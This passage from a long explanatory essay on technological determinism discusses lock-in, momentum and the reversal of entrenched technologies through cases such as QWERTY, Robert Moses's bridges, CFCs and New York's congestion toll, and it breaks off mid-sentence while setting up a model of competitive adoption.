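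Pelto studied one small community, however, and it was going through other changes that might have led some families to leave herding anyway. The Skolts were refugees. Finland had ceded their homeland around Petsamo to the Soviet Union in 1944, and the government resettled them at Sevettijärvi in 1949, on unfamiliar pastures. Their children went away to school, and pensions and other state payments gave families an income that didn't depend on reindeer. The anthropologist Tim Ingold, who lived among the Skolts in the early 1970s, gave much more attention to the resettlement and the welfare state in *The Skolt Lapps Today* (1976) than Pelto did.

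Later events in the rest of Finland also suggest that snowmobiles don't necessarily ruin herding. The country's reindeer population roughly doubled between the early 1970s and about 1990, when snowmobiles were standard equipment, and officials began to worry that there were too many animals for the pastures. Herders had learned to manage less tame animals, and many now fed them through the winter. This doesn't refute Pelto, since the national herd can grow while small owners disappear, but it means the collapse at Sevettijärvi depended on local conditions as well as on the snowmobile.

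The snowmobile almost certainly changed how the Skolts herded and made herding more expensive. It probably also caused much of the new inequality, though nobody can say how much without a similar community that had no snowmobiles to compare. No one intended the result. Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence of self-reinforcing spread, because snowmobiles made the herds wilder, and wilder herds were hard to manage on skis.

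### Robert Moses's bridges

Langdon Winner made the bridges famous in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, built parkways from the city to the parks and beaches of Long Island. Many of the bridges over them are very low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Moses had them built low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. This would have made it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly depended on public transport, to reach Jones Beach, Moses's favourite park.

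Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Caro's main witness was Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses for many years. Shapiro said Moses reasoned that a later government could easily repeal a law against buses but would be unlikely to tear down a bridge.

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged the story in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999). He pointed out that the authorities already banned buses and lorries from parkways, so higher bridges wouldn't have let any buses through. Low bridges were common on American parkways because they were cheaper and suited the landscaping. Buses could also take other roads to the beach. In a reply to Joerges the same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper mentioned a timetable for buses to the beach.

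In 2017 the urban historian Thomas Campanella compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the same period near New York. Clearances averaged about nine feet on the Southern State and just over ten on the Hutchinson River and Saw Mill parkways. Campanella concluded that Shapiro was probably right. The measurements show that Moses's bridges were unusually low, but not why. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner says, they couldn't have passed under the other parkways' bridges either. The difference in clearance would have mattered only for much lower buses.

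So the bridges probably kept out few people beyond those the bus ban and the price of a car already excluded. It is uncertain whether Moses meant them to keep people out. Shapiro's recollection is real evidence, but he gave it some forty years after the event.

Even if every part of the story is true, it isn't an example of autonomous technology, because the bridges would be having the effect Moses built them to have. They don't pursue his goal themselves, since they can't respond if a bus company finds another route. Nor does one low bridge make the next one more likely. The bridges can, however, outlast the person who wanted them. Moses lost power in 1968, but lorry drivers who stray onto the parkways still hit his bridges. Those crashes are an unintended effect, though much less sinister than the one Winner described.

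### Common mistakes in arguing from history

Writers often choose a case because its outcome was dramatic. Suppose a hundred villages buy snowmobiles and herding collapses in five of them. A book about one of the five could be accurate and still mislead readers about the effects of snowmobiles. Explaining feudalism by looking for an invention that came just before it has the same fault, because some invention can be found in any century. The two plough studies are more trustworthy on this point because the economists didn't choose societies by how they turned out. Their sources, the Ethnographic Atlas and the map of European regions, include places where little happened.

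Writers can just as easily overlook places where the same technology had a different effect. Alesina and colleagues mention one such place, the north-eastern United States, which the economic historians Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff studied. Women and children there added relatively little to farm output, so they were free to take jobs in the early factories. Farming that gave women little to do in the fields thus helped bring them into paid work, the opposite of what Boserup's theory would predict. A single exception doesn't overturn an average across 165 countries, but a writer who had studied only New England might have concluded that the plough helped women enter paid work.

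Another mistake is to treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one. A knight probably needed stirrups to fight the way White described, but that doesn't mean stirrups were enough to produce knights. The heavy plough needed several oxen, sometimes as many as eight, and few peasants could afford a whole team. They had to pool their animals, which required neighbours willing to share and an agreement on whose strip to plough first. A village that had the plough but no such agreement would have gained very little from it.

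Critics of determinism can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a technology was unimportant because it wasn't enough by itself. The peasants' cooperation wasn't enough by itself either, since they couldn't have drained a clay field without the mouldboard. Asking how much a technology contributed is usually more useful than asking whether it was *the* cause, although only the two plough studies have enough data for even a rough answer.

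## Why are established technologies hard to remove, and when have people removed them?

Replacing Robert Moses's low bridges would be very expensive, which is one reason most of them are still there. A sociotechnical system is harder to remove than a bridge because people have trained to run it, built businesses on it and written laws around it. Historians often attribute this difficulty to momentum, and economists to lock-in. The two ideas overlap, but they imply different ways of removing a technology.

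### Momentum in electric power

Technological momentum is the resistance to change that a large system gains as investments, skills and interests build up around it. The term comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) compares the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that Hughes thought the technology's course depended on social pressures as well as on what the equipment could do, so he didn't think the technology drove itself.

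Money already spent is the simplest source of momentum. Suppose electricity from an old power station costs $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is fuel and wages and $30 is construction. A new type of station could produce it for $40, including construction. The utility will still keep the old station running, because it can't get the construction money back and running the station costs only $30. Thomas Edison began supplying lower Manhattan with direct current in 1882, and within about ten years engineers knew that alternating current was much cheaper to send over long distances. But they kept the old networks and built converters to link the two systems. New York's utility didn't cut off its last direct-current customer until 2007.

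Standards also tie a system to old decisions. In the 1890s, Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Japan still has two grids that engineers can't connect directly. After the 2011 tsunami closed power stations in the east, converters could bring in only about a gigawatt from the west, roughly the output of one large reactor.

Skilled workers may carry a technology into new fields because they need something to do. In a 1969 article, Hughes described how the German chemical firm BASF built a team of experts in high-pressure chemistry, at first to make ammonia. After the First World War the team had more plant and skill than work, so it moved on to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol couldn't compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi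 government. Hughes thought the momentum of this work helped draw the firm into the agreement.

Organisations also defend the systems that support them. Before the First World War, by Hughes's count, Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. Bigger stations would have been cheaper to run. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, explains that electric power is more efficient when a system serves a wide area with different levels of demand through the day. But London's councils and small companies wanted to keep their own stations, and this momentum protected the small systems from being replaced by a large one. Britain began building a national grid only after Parliament intervened in 1926.

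Hughes wrote in 1987 that large systems don't become autonomous even after long growth, although their momentum can make them look that way. Systems can also lose momentum. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's account to what happens to mature systems after the momentum phase.

### How lock-in differs

Lock-in is a state in which any single user would lose more than they gain by leaving an established technology, even if a better one exists. The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can choose either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. After that, a driver who switches alone will probably crash.

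Nobody needs to defend driving on the left for it to continue, and no company makes money from it. Momentum differs mainly in that it depends on people and organisations with something to lose. It can also exist without lock-in. For example, a coal company may lobby to keep a power station open even when every customer could easily buy electricity from someone else.

Lock-in and momentum also call for different remedies. Lock-in calls for coordination, as when Sweden switched to driving on the right. About 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum wanted to stay on the left, but parliament decided in 1963 to switch, and the whole country changed sides early on the morning of 3 September 1967. Overcoming momentum also requires somebody to outvote, buy out or compensate the people who benefit from the old system. Many real cases need both remedies. Unruh argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that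 technological and institutional forces together keep industrial economies on fossil fuels, despite remedies that appear to cost nothing overall. His "lock-in" therefore includes much of what Hughes called momentum.

### Arthur's model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out the best-known model of how lock-in arises. Two kinds of buyer, R and S, arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the value of each choice as follows, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already bought A and B:

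| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

R-buyers naturally prefer A, so $a_R > b_R$, and S-buyers naturally prefer B. The numbers $r$ and $s$ are what each earlier sale adds to the value of a technology, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. When they are positive, the technologies have increasing returns. An S-buyer will give up B and take A once

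$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets far enough ahead.

Arthur's examples include steam and petrol cars in the 1890s. Suppose country drivers value a steam car at 10 and a petrol car at 7.5, while town drivers value them the other way round. Each car already sold adds 1 to the value of its type. Once either type leads by three cars, every new buyer will prefer it, because the lead adds 3, which is more than the 2.5 difference between the two values.

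Ten people now buy cars in this order: country, country, town, country, country, country, town, town, town, town. After five sales, steam leads four to one. The sixth buyer also chooses steam. Steam is then worth 12.5 to the seventh buyer, a town driver, and petrol is worth 11, so that driver buys steam. The last three buyers do the same, and steam wins nine to one. If the same ten people buy in the opposite order, the first three choose petrol and so do the other seven.

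Drivers had the same tastes in both versions, and none of them chose foolishly. If the population has equal numbers of town and country drivers, each type of car starts with an even chance of winning. When steam is ahead by $d$ cars and neither side has yet won, its chance of winning is $(d+3)/6$, so winning the first sale raises its chance from a half to two-thirds. On average, one type wins permanently after nine sales.

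A slightly different example shows how the worse technology can win. Suppose all buyers are alike. A petrol car is worth 10 to them at first and gains 1 with each petrol sale, while a steam car is worth 9 and gains 2 with each steam sale. The first buyer chooses petrol, which makes petrol more attractive to the second, so every later buyer chooses it too. After ten sales, a petrol car is worth 20. A steam car is still worth 9 because nobody has bought one, though it would be worth 29 if all ten buyers had chosen steam. At the start, a subsidy of a little over 1 would have been enough to get buyers to choose steam, but after ten petrol sales it would have to be more than 11.

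The order of arrival matters in this way only when returns increase with adoption. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so buyers turn to other sources and several technologies share the market. Arthur noted that two technologies could also coexist if the gains from experience eventually ran out.

In the model, technologies spread purely through self-reinforcement. They pursue no goals, and there are no sellers to promote them. In practice, a steam-car company that expected to win in the long run could have sold its first cars at a loss, which might have changed the result. Arthur suggested that steam might have been better than petrol if engineers had developed it properly, though he advised caution about such engineering claims. The model shows that a worse technology can win, but we need historical evidence to establish that this has happened.

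### The dispute over QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous historical case. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington began making his machine in 1873. In the early 1880s the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars had no jamming problem. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

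David attributed this to the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which typists first learned on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that employers had. It was cheap for manufacturers to change the keys and expensive for typists to retrain, so manufacturers adopted the keyboard typists knew. David concluded that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining a typist on the keyboard August Dvorak had patented in 1936 would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

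Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their argument published in Reason, they describe searching several libraries for the Navy's report on retraining typists before getting a copy from a Dvorak organisation in Vermont. In the Navy's study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who took further training on QWERTY improved from 29 to about 37.

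The comparison was unfair, however. The report measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but for the QWERTY group it used the averages of the first four and last four tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. They also reported evidence that Dvorak, who was then a naval officer and owned the patent on his keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

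A government trial in 1956 found no case for changing keyboards, but it had only 20 typists, so it can't rule out a small advantage for Dvorak. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) argued that even an advantage of a few per cent should have been enough for Dvorak to win if there had been no obstacles. This seems too strong, because a typist might reasonably decide that a few per cent isn't worth weeks of practice.

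Neil Kay later became much more sceptical about QWERTY as an example of lock-in. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) counted how often typing a Mark Twain book would have used two neighbouring typebars in succession, which risked a jam. Such pairs would have occurred 146 times in about 145,000 words with QWERTY, and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore an excellent design for the 1873 machine. But this doesn't contradict David's main story, in which a sensible solution outlived the problem it solved.

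Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory, complaining that models like David's leave "little or no role for entrepreneurs" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's 2021 blog post *Battle of the Keys*). The post also describes a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which players didn't remain stuck with the inferior product. But the players didn't have years of typing practice to give up, so the experiment tests only part of David's explanation.

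QWERTY is good evidence that early choices can last, but not that they leave markets stuck with a much worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis's harshest category, "third-degree" path dependence, covers only outcomes that were both regrettable and avoidable. In *QWERTY in the Long Run*, Langlois (2009) points out that an outcome was avoidable only if some other institution could have chosen better at the time. No committee in the 1890s could have chosen Dvorak's keyboard, because he hadn't invented it yet. Although most computer users can now change their layout in the settings, hardly any do.

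### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments face a dilemma about when to control a technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they can see those effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

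Arthur's model shows how the second half of the dilemma can happen, since the subsidy needed to change course grew from just over 1 to more than 11 over ten sales. The first half is less reliable. People knew in the 1920s that fast cars killed pedestrians, and economists knew by 1962 that new urban roads would fill up, so ignorance wasn't always the obstacle. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly. That is sensible, but it doesn't help with technologies that are already widespread. For those, the useful evidence comes from cases in which people have reversed course.

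### Dutch and Parisian streets

Traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1971, more than 400 of them children. The next year the journalist Vic Langenhoff, who had lost a daughter in a collision, wrote an article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" (stop the child murder), and a national protest movement took the name. Parents and cyclists blocked streets and lobbied ministers. The 1973 oil crisis helped them, because the government banned driving on several Sundays and people saw what the streets were like without cars.

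Officials and planners then changed the streets over about two decades. In 1976 the government gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must move at about walking pace. It also paid for showpiece cycle routes in The Hague and Tilburg. These mostly drew cyclists from nearby streets, so Delft tried a complete network in the 1980s. The work continues, and by common estimates Dutch authorities spend around €30 per person on cycling every year.

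Dutch road deaths had fallen by about four-fifths by 2023. Deaths fell by almost the same proportion in Great Britain without the street changes that campaigners often credit for the Dutch decline. Seat belts, safer cars and stricter drink-driving laws were among the causes there. Cycling is better evidence of a reversal. It declined steeply during the 1950s and 1960s, but the Dutch still make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. The country has more than three times as many cars as in 1970, but drivers have lost priority on many ordinary streets.

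Paris started later and went further in the centre. Mayor Bertrand Delanoë began taking lanes from cars after his election in 2001, and his successor, Anne Hidalgo, mayor from 2014 to 2026, did much more. In 2016 she closed the expressway along the right bank of the Seine. A court annulled the closure in 2018 because of flaws in the environmental study, so the city issued a new order on other grounds, which remained in force. The city's two main cycling plans had budgets of about €150 million and €250 million. According to the city, car traffic within its limits has fallen by about half since the early 2000s.

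Some of the traffic moved elsewhere. The economist Léa Bou Sleiman found that the riverside closure increased congestion and pollution around the ring road, where many poorer people live. The ring road still carries about a million vehicles a day. Central Paris was an unusually easy place to restrict cars because it has a dense metro and most households there don't own a car. Many of the drivers who objected lived in the suburbs and couldn't vote in the city's elections.

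### New York's congestion charge

New York chose to charge drivers rather than remove lanes. The state legislature did not approve a plan by Mayor Michael Bloomberg in 2008, but passed a new one in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul postponed it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and revived it after the November elections with the main car toll cut from $15 to $9. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subways and buses, began charging drivers who enter Manhattan below 60th Street in January 2025. Its contract for building and running the toll equipment was worth about $500 million.

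The MTA reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the toll, so almost nine in ten still came. The toll raised $500 million that year for trains and buses, as Uebelacker (2026) notes in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*. That roughly covered the cost of its equipment, though drivers would count the money as a cost to them. A toll can keep traffic down where a wider road can't, because each extra driver who might fill the empty space has to pay to use it.

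President Trump's transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, ordered New York to end the toll in February 2025. The MTA sued, and Judge Lewis Liman ruled in its favour in March 2026. The government appealed, arguing that a federal agency can withdraw an approval when its priorities change (Streetsblog NYC, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026). In July the appeals court rejected a separate challenge from two suburban counties, which had argued that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). In November a New Jersey judge dismissed a claim for refunds (Chiem, *Suit Seeking NYC Congestion Pricing Toll Refunds Dismissed*, 2026).

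The federal appeal was still pending at the end of November 2026. By then the MTA had successfully defended the toll in nine lawsuits, according to *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) in Streetsblog NYC, which favours the toll. If the government wins, removing the toll could take much less time than introducing it did.

### The end of CFCs

The most complete reversal was the removal of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists developed around 1930 as safe replacements for poisonous refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the industry resisted wider controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

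Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing at first to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence and substitutes improved, they brought the date forward. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, 36 years after the first warning. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund to help poorer ones switch. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed much of the advantage of refusing to join.

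DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years, but by the late 1980s it supported a treaty and was developing substitutes to sell. Its engineers and factories were still useful, and customers could still buy refrigerators. The refrigeration industry's momentum therefore partly favoured the change, as long as governments required everyone to make it.

CFCs haven't entirely gone. Old foam and equipment still leak them, and in 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one type. Other researchers traced these largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Many of the replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. The ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066.

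### Conditions for reversal

In these cases, people could still do most of what the old technology had let them do. Parisians had the metro, the Dutch still had bicycles, and refrigerators worked with other chemicals. People in an American suburb without buses or nearby shops would find it much harder to give up cars, whatever they thought of them. So a technology's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove. CFCs had been in use for more than fifty years when governments agreed to control them, but substitutes could be used in almost the same machines.

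It also helped to have an authority that could bind everyone at once, as the CFC treaty bound manufacturers and the Swedish parliament bound drivers. New York lost years because the city, the state and the federal government all had to agree, and each could obstruct the others. Reformers usually had something to offer the people who stood to lose, such as a market for new chemicals or better trains. They also had time, since even the quicker reversals took more than a decade from the first serious proposal.

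These conditions don't guarantee success. Voters in Edinburgh in 2005 and Manchester in 2008 rejected congestion charges by about three to one or more, although both cities had buses and both plans promised money for public transport. Stockholm held its referendum in 2006, after a seven-month trial. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but after seeing the emptier streets, a narrow majority voted to keep it. Collingridge's point about foresight seems to apply to removing technologies as well as introducing them, because people find it hard to judge life without a technology until they have tried it.

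## Does technology as a whole follow a course nobody chooses?

Governments phased out CFCs without giving up refrigeration, and the world now has many more refrigerators than it had in 1987. Some writers think this is typical. They accept that people can change or remove a particular technology, but argue that technology as a whole keeps developing in a direction that nobody chose and nobody can do much about. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a suburb built for cars is hard to undo, and it is harder to test because there is only one history of technology.

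### Ellul and the most efficient method

Jacques Ellul made the most extreme version of the claim. He wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods, in every field, that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient available. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) explains that this includes machines but also rules, procedures and institutions. Ellul thought that human needs had once determined how technique developed, but that its "own internal necessities" now did.

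Ellul didn't deny that people make decisions. Suppose a hospital manager compares two timetables for an operating theatre and picks the one that allows twelve operations a day over the one that allows ten. Ellul would say that she hasn't really chosen anything, because a machine could have compared the numbers and reached the same answer. Winner quotes Ellul's description of the human being as "a device for recording effects and results".

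Ellul also thought that technical solutions create problems that call for more technical solutions. Hanks and Hanks give the example of coal-fired power stations, which cause acid rain, so engineers fit scrubbers to the chimneys. Hanks and Hanks accept that American environmental campaigners won victories, such as the clean air laws. But Ellul could reply that these victories led to better equipment without changing the larger system.

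It is hard to think of any evidence against his theory that Ellul would have accepted. Winner, who calls the work an "elaborate hall of mirrors", complains that even planning and public opinion, which might restrain technique, are products of it in Ellul's account.

A method is efficient only relative to a goal, so efficiency can't determine which goals people pursue. The hospital's first timetable is more efficient only if the manager wants as many operations as possible. If she cares more about exhausted nurses or emergency patients, the second may be better. Ellul answered that people have stopped thinking about their goals, and that words such as "happiness" and "justice" no longer mean much to them. That is a claim about people, and one could look for evidence of it.

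### Winner on drift and changing goals

Winner learned a good deal from Ellul but saw no need to treat technique as one thing that behaves the same way everywhere. He preferred to speak of "technological drift", in which firms and governments introduce many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and these interact in ways that nobody predicts or oversees. He cited the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, when technology changes quickly and the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. If Heilbroner was right, better institutions could end the drift.

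The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decided to build supertankers, and engineers decided how to design them. Those decisions are part of the cause when a badly built tanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil. But Winner thinks it makes little sense to tell the people on the beach that "we" chose this, since nobody consulted them. Drift is also a problem for the usual theory of democracy, in which people who stand to lose from a change organise against it. They can't organise against an effect they don't know about, and it may be irreversible by the time they notice.

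Winner's other main idea is "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In reverse adaptation, a tool changes what people want, though people usually assume that they choose tools to get what they already want. The wish to get about becomes a wish for a car, and therefore for the roads and fuel that a car requires. His best example is the American college entrance test. Computers could mark multiple-choice answers but not essays, so ambitious students practised multiple-choice questions. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing unless the test required it.

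The later history of the test fits Winner's view better than Ellul's. The College Board added a compulsory essay in 2005, made it optional in 2016 and dropped it almost everywhere in 2021. So the people in charge could recognise the problem and try to correct it. But reverse adaptation continued. Soon after the essay was introduced, Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, noticed that markers tended to give longer essays higher scores, and he taught students how to exploit this.

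Winner gives examples of reverse adaptation but doesn't measure how common it is. He doesn't call it inevitable, though he finds it hard to imagine how people could avoid it in the long run. If reverse adaptation is common, it would explain why technology can seem to follow its own course even when people get what they ask for. It wouldn't show that the course has any particular direction, because different tools would change people's goals in different ways.

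### Kelly's ratchet

Kevin Kelly thinks technology has a direction. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argued that it tends to become more complex, diverse and specialised, as he believes living things do. The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* adds that technology almost never goes backwards, because societies rarely give up something that works unless they have something better. Old technologies usually survive alongside new ones. For example, people still buy more bicycles than cars each year.

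Kelly explains this partly by momentum and partly by the way one technology creates a need for others. Textile machinery increased the demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines were made of iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods then required railways, which used still more iron.

He also borrows a fable from the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Tempus adds one part at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, so he never loses more than a few minutes' work. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, Hora finishes a given unit without one about 90% of the time, but Tempus finishes a whole watch only about once in 23,000 attempts. Engineers work like Hora when they build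 a phone from existing chips and batteries. If the phone fails, people still know how to make batteries, so complexity can accumulate.

The fable explains well why progress rarely collapses, but both watchmakers already know what they want to make. A computer experiment that The Technium offers as evidence that technology organises itself has the same limitation. Brian Arthur, whose model of lock-in appeared earlier, and his colleague Wolfgang Polak used a program to combine simple logic circuits at random and keep the useful ones. Similar complicated circuits appeared each time the program ran. But Arthur and Polak had listed in advance the tasks a circuit could be useful for. The experiment shows that people with the same needs may arrive at similar inventions, but it doesn't show that technology creates those needs.

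Kelly's claim that very few technologies have been lost is also less certain than it looks. One of the losses he lists is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for predicting eclipses. Historians know how sophisticated it was only because divers found one in a shipwreck. Other inventions may have disappeared without leaving any evidence, so nobody can count them.

### The technosphere

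In papers published in 2014, the American geologist Peter Haff used the word "technosphere" for the world's large technical networks and the people and organisations that run them. He treated it as a new part of the Earth, comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere, with people among its components.

The technosphere is enormous, though its weight depends on what one includes. Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimated it at about 30 trillion tonnes in 2017, but much of that was farmed soil and seabed disturbed by trawlers. In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues counted only the objects and materials that people had made and were still using, and got about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things. Human-made mass had been about 3% of living mass in 1900 and was doubling about every twenty years. Counting the water in living things would delay the point at which human-made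 mass caught up until the 2030s.

Most of the 1.1 trillion tonnes is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, and the mass of these materials doesn't show that technology is autonomous. Haff instead bases his argument for autonomy on some general rules about large systems and their parts. One is that most people can't significantly influence a large technological system. Another is that most people have to do some work that keeps the technosphere going. A third is that the technosphere must provide conditions in which most people can survive and function, since it would stop without them.

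The rule about influence is plausible for individuals, since a commuter who refuses to drive for a year won't change the oil industry. It applies much less to governments, firms and movements. Jonathan Donges and colleagues objected in 2017 that Haff had taken an extreme position on how little people can do. A few dozen governments, themselves parts of the technosphere, began removing CFCs from a worldwide industry.

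### The constructivist answer

All these theories describe technology in broad terms. In the 1980s, social constructivists began to study individual inventions closely and found people arguing about what to make. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 article "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" uses the bicycle as its main example.

Pinch and Bijker thought that only hindsight makes the penny-farthing of the 1870s look like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle. Its pedals turned the huge front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn. Whether the high wheel was a good design or a problem depended on who was judging it. Athletic young men liked the speed and didn't mind the danger, but many women and older men saw a machine that could throw them over the handlebars.

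People also disagreed about air-filled tyres at first. John Dunlop introduced them in 1888 to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists didn't consider vibration a problem, and spectators laughed at the fat tyres. The argument ended after riders with air tyres began winning races, because racers then wanted the tyres for speed and everyone else wanted them for comfort. Pinch and Bijker estimate that the low-wheeled safety bicycle took 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the standard design.

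The historian Nick Clayton later disputed some of their facts. The case also shows only that social groups affected which problems makers tried to solve and how long the solution took. It is much weaker evidence that makers could have ended up with a different bicycle. A chain and gears let a small wheel travel as far per turn of the pedals as a large one, without putting the rider's head two and a half metres above the road. Once chains were good and cheap, it is hard to imagine any society continuing to use the penny-farthing for commuting.

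Constructivists also object to the way determinists talk. Leo Marx, for example, warned that "technology" can be mistaken for an agent. People who blame technology for a change may stop asking who owns it or gives the orders. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the term "AI", arguing that it doesn't name a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. On this view, saying that AI will take people's jobs leaves out the managers who buy particular programs and dismiss particular workers.

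Talk of technical progress can hide the decisions behind a technology, and nuclear power is a good example. In 1957 the US Congress limited how much the owner of a nuclear power station would have to pay after an accident. Hanks and Hanks say that full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. They use the law to show how large technologies backed by powerful institutions override resistance. But the law supports the constructivists at least as well, since commercial nuclear power can be traced partly to the legislators who voted for it.

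The constructivist method has a weakness too, which is that it can't show whether a different decision would have lasted. A historian who reads the minutes of every meeting will find people making decisions, because that is what minutes record. But if a board refuses to buy new machines and the firm goes bankrupt five years later as a result, the minutes will record the board's free choice but not that the firm couldn't survive it.

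### How competition could force people's hand

In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to explain how both sides could be right. He sorted determinist claims by how independent of people's wishes technology is supposed to be and how strongly it is supposed to shape society.

The mildest claims are about what Dafoe, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, calls technological politics, in which people build their aims into objects. He gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours the example of the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots. In that case somebody is clearly in control. Stronger claims, about momentum, are that a large system can limit what later generations do, regardless of what they want. The strongest claims are that technology as a whole develops in a direction that people can do little to change.

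Dafoe points out that the evidence for each claim depends on the scale of the study. A researcher who studies one workshop over ten years will find choices and accidents, while one who studies the whole world over a thousand years will find buildings getting taller and transport getting faster. Some of these long trends don't look like the result of what people wanted. He notes that farming spread over most of the world even though the median person's health probably declined after its invention.

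Dafoe called his explanation "military–economic adaptationism". Lynn White had said that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it. Dafoe replied in his interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The group may then have to adopt it too, or lose land or customers to the rival.

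Japan is the standard example. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within decades they were deciding battles. After the Tokugawa shoguns had unified the country and restricted foreign contact, their government limited gun-making, and samurai went back to the sword. Lords still kept stocks of matchlocks, and farmers used them to scare animals, so The Technium exaggerates when it says that Japan gave up the gun for two centuries. But Japan did stop keeping up with European weapons, and it could do so safely while it had no serious enemy. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet in 1854, and the shogun's government signed a treaty. Within twenty years Japan was building modern warships and conscripting a Western-style army.

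Japanese officials disagreed about what to do in 1853, and their arguments mattered a great deal to Japanese politics. But every faction that hoped to keep the country independent had to decide how to respond to steamships and modern artillery, and most reached the same answer.

### How a small advantage adds up

A simple model shows how such pressure works over time. Let $p_t$ be the adopters' share of the total in year $t$, where the total might be a region's wealth or population. Suppose the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a fixed proportion $g$ each year, either because adopters prosper or because others join them. Then

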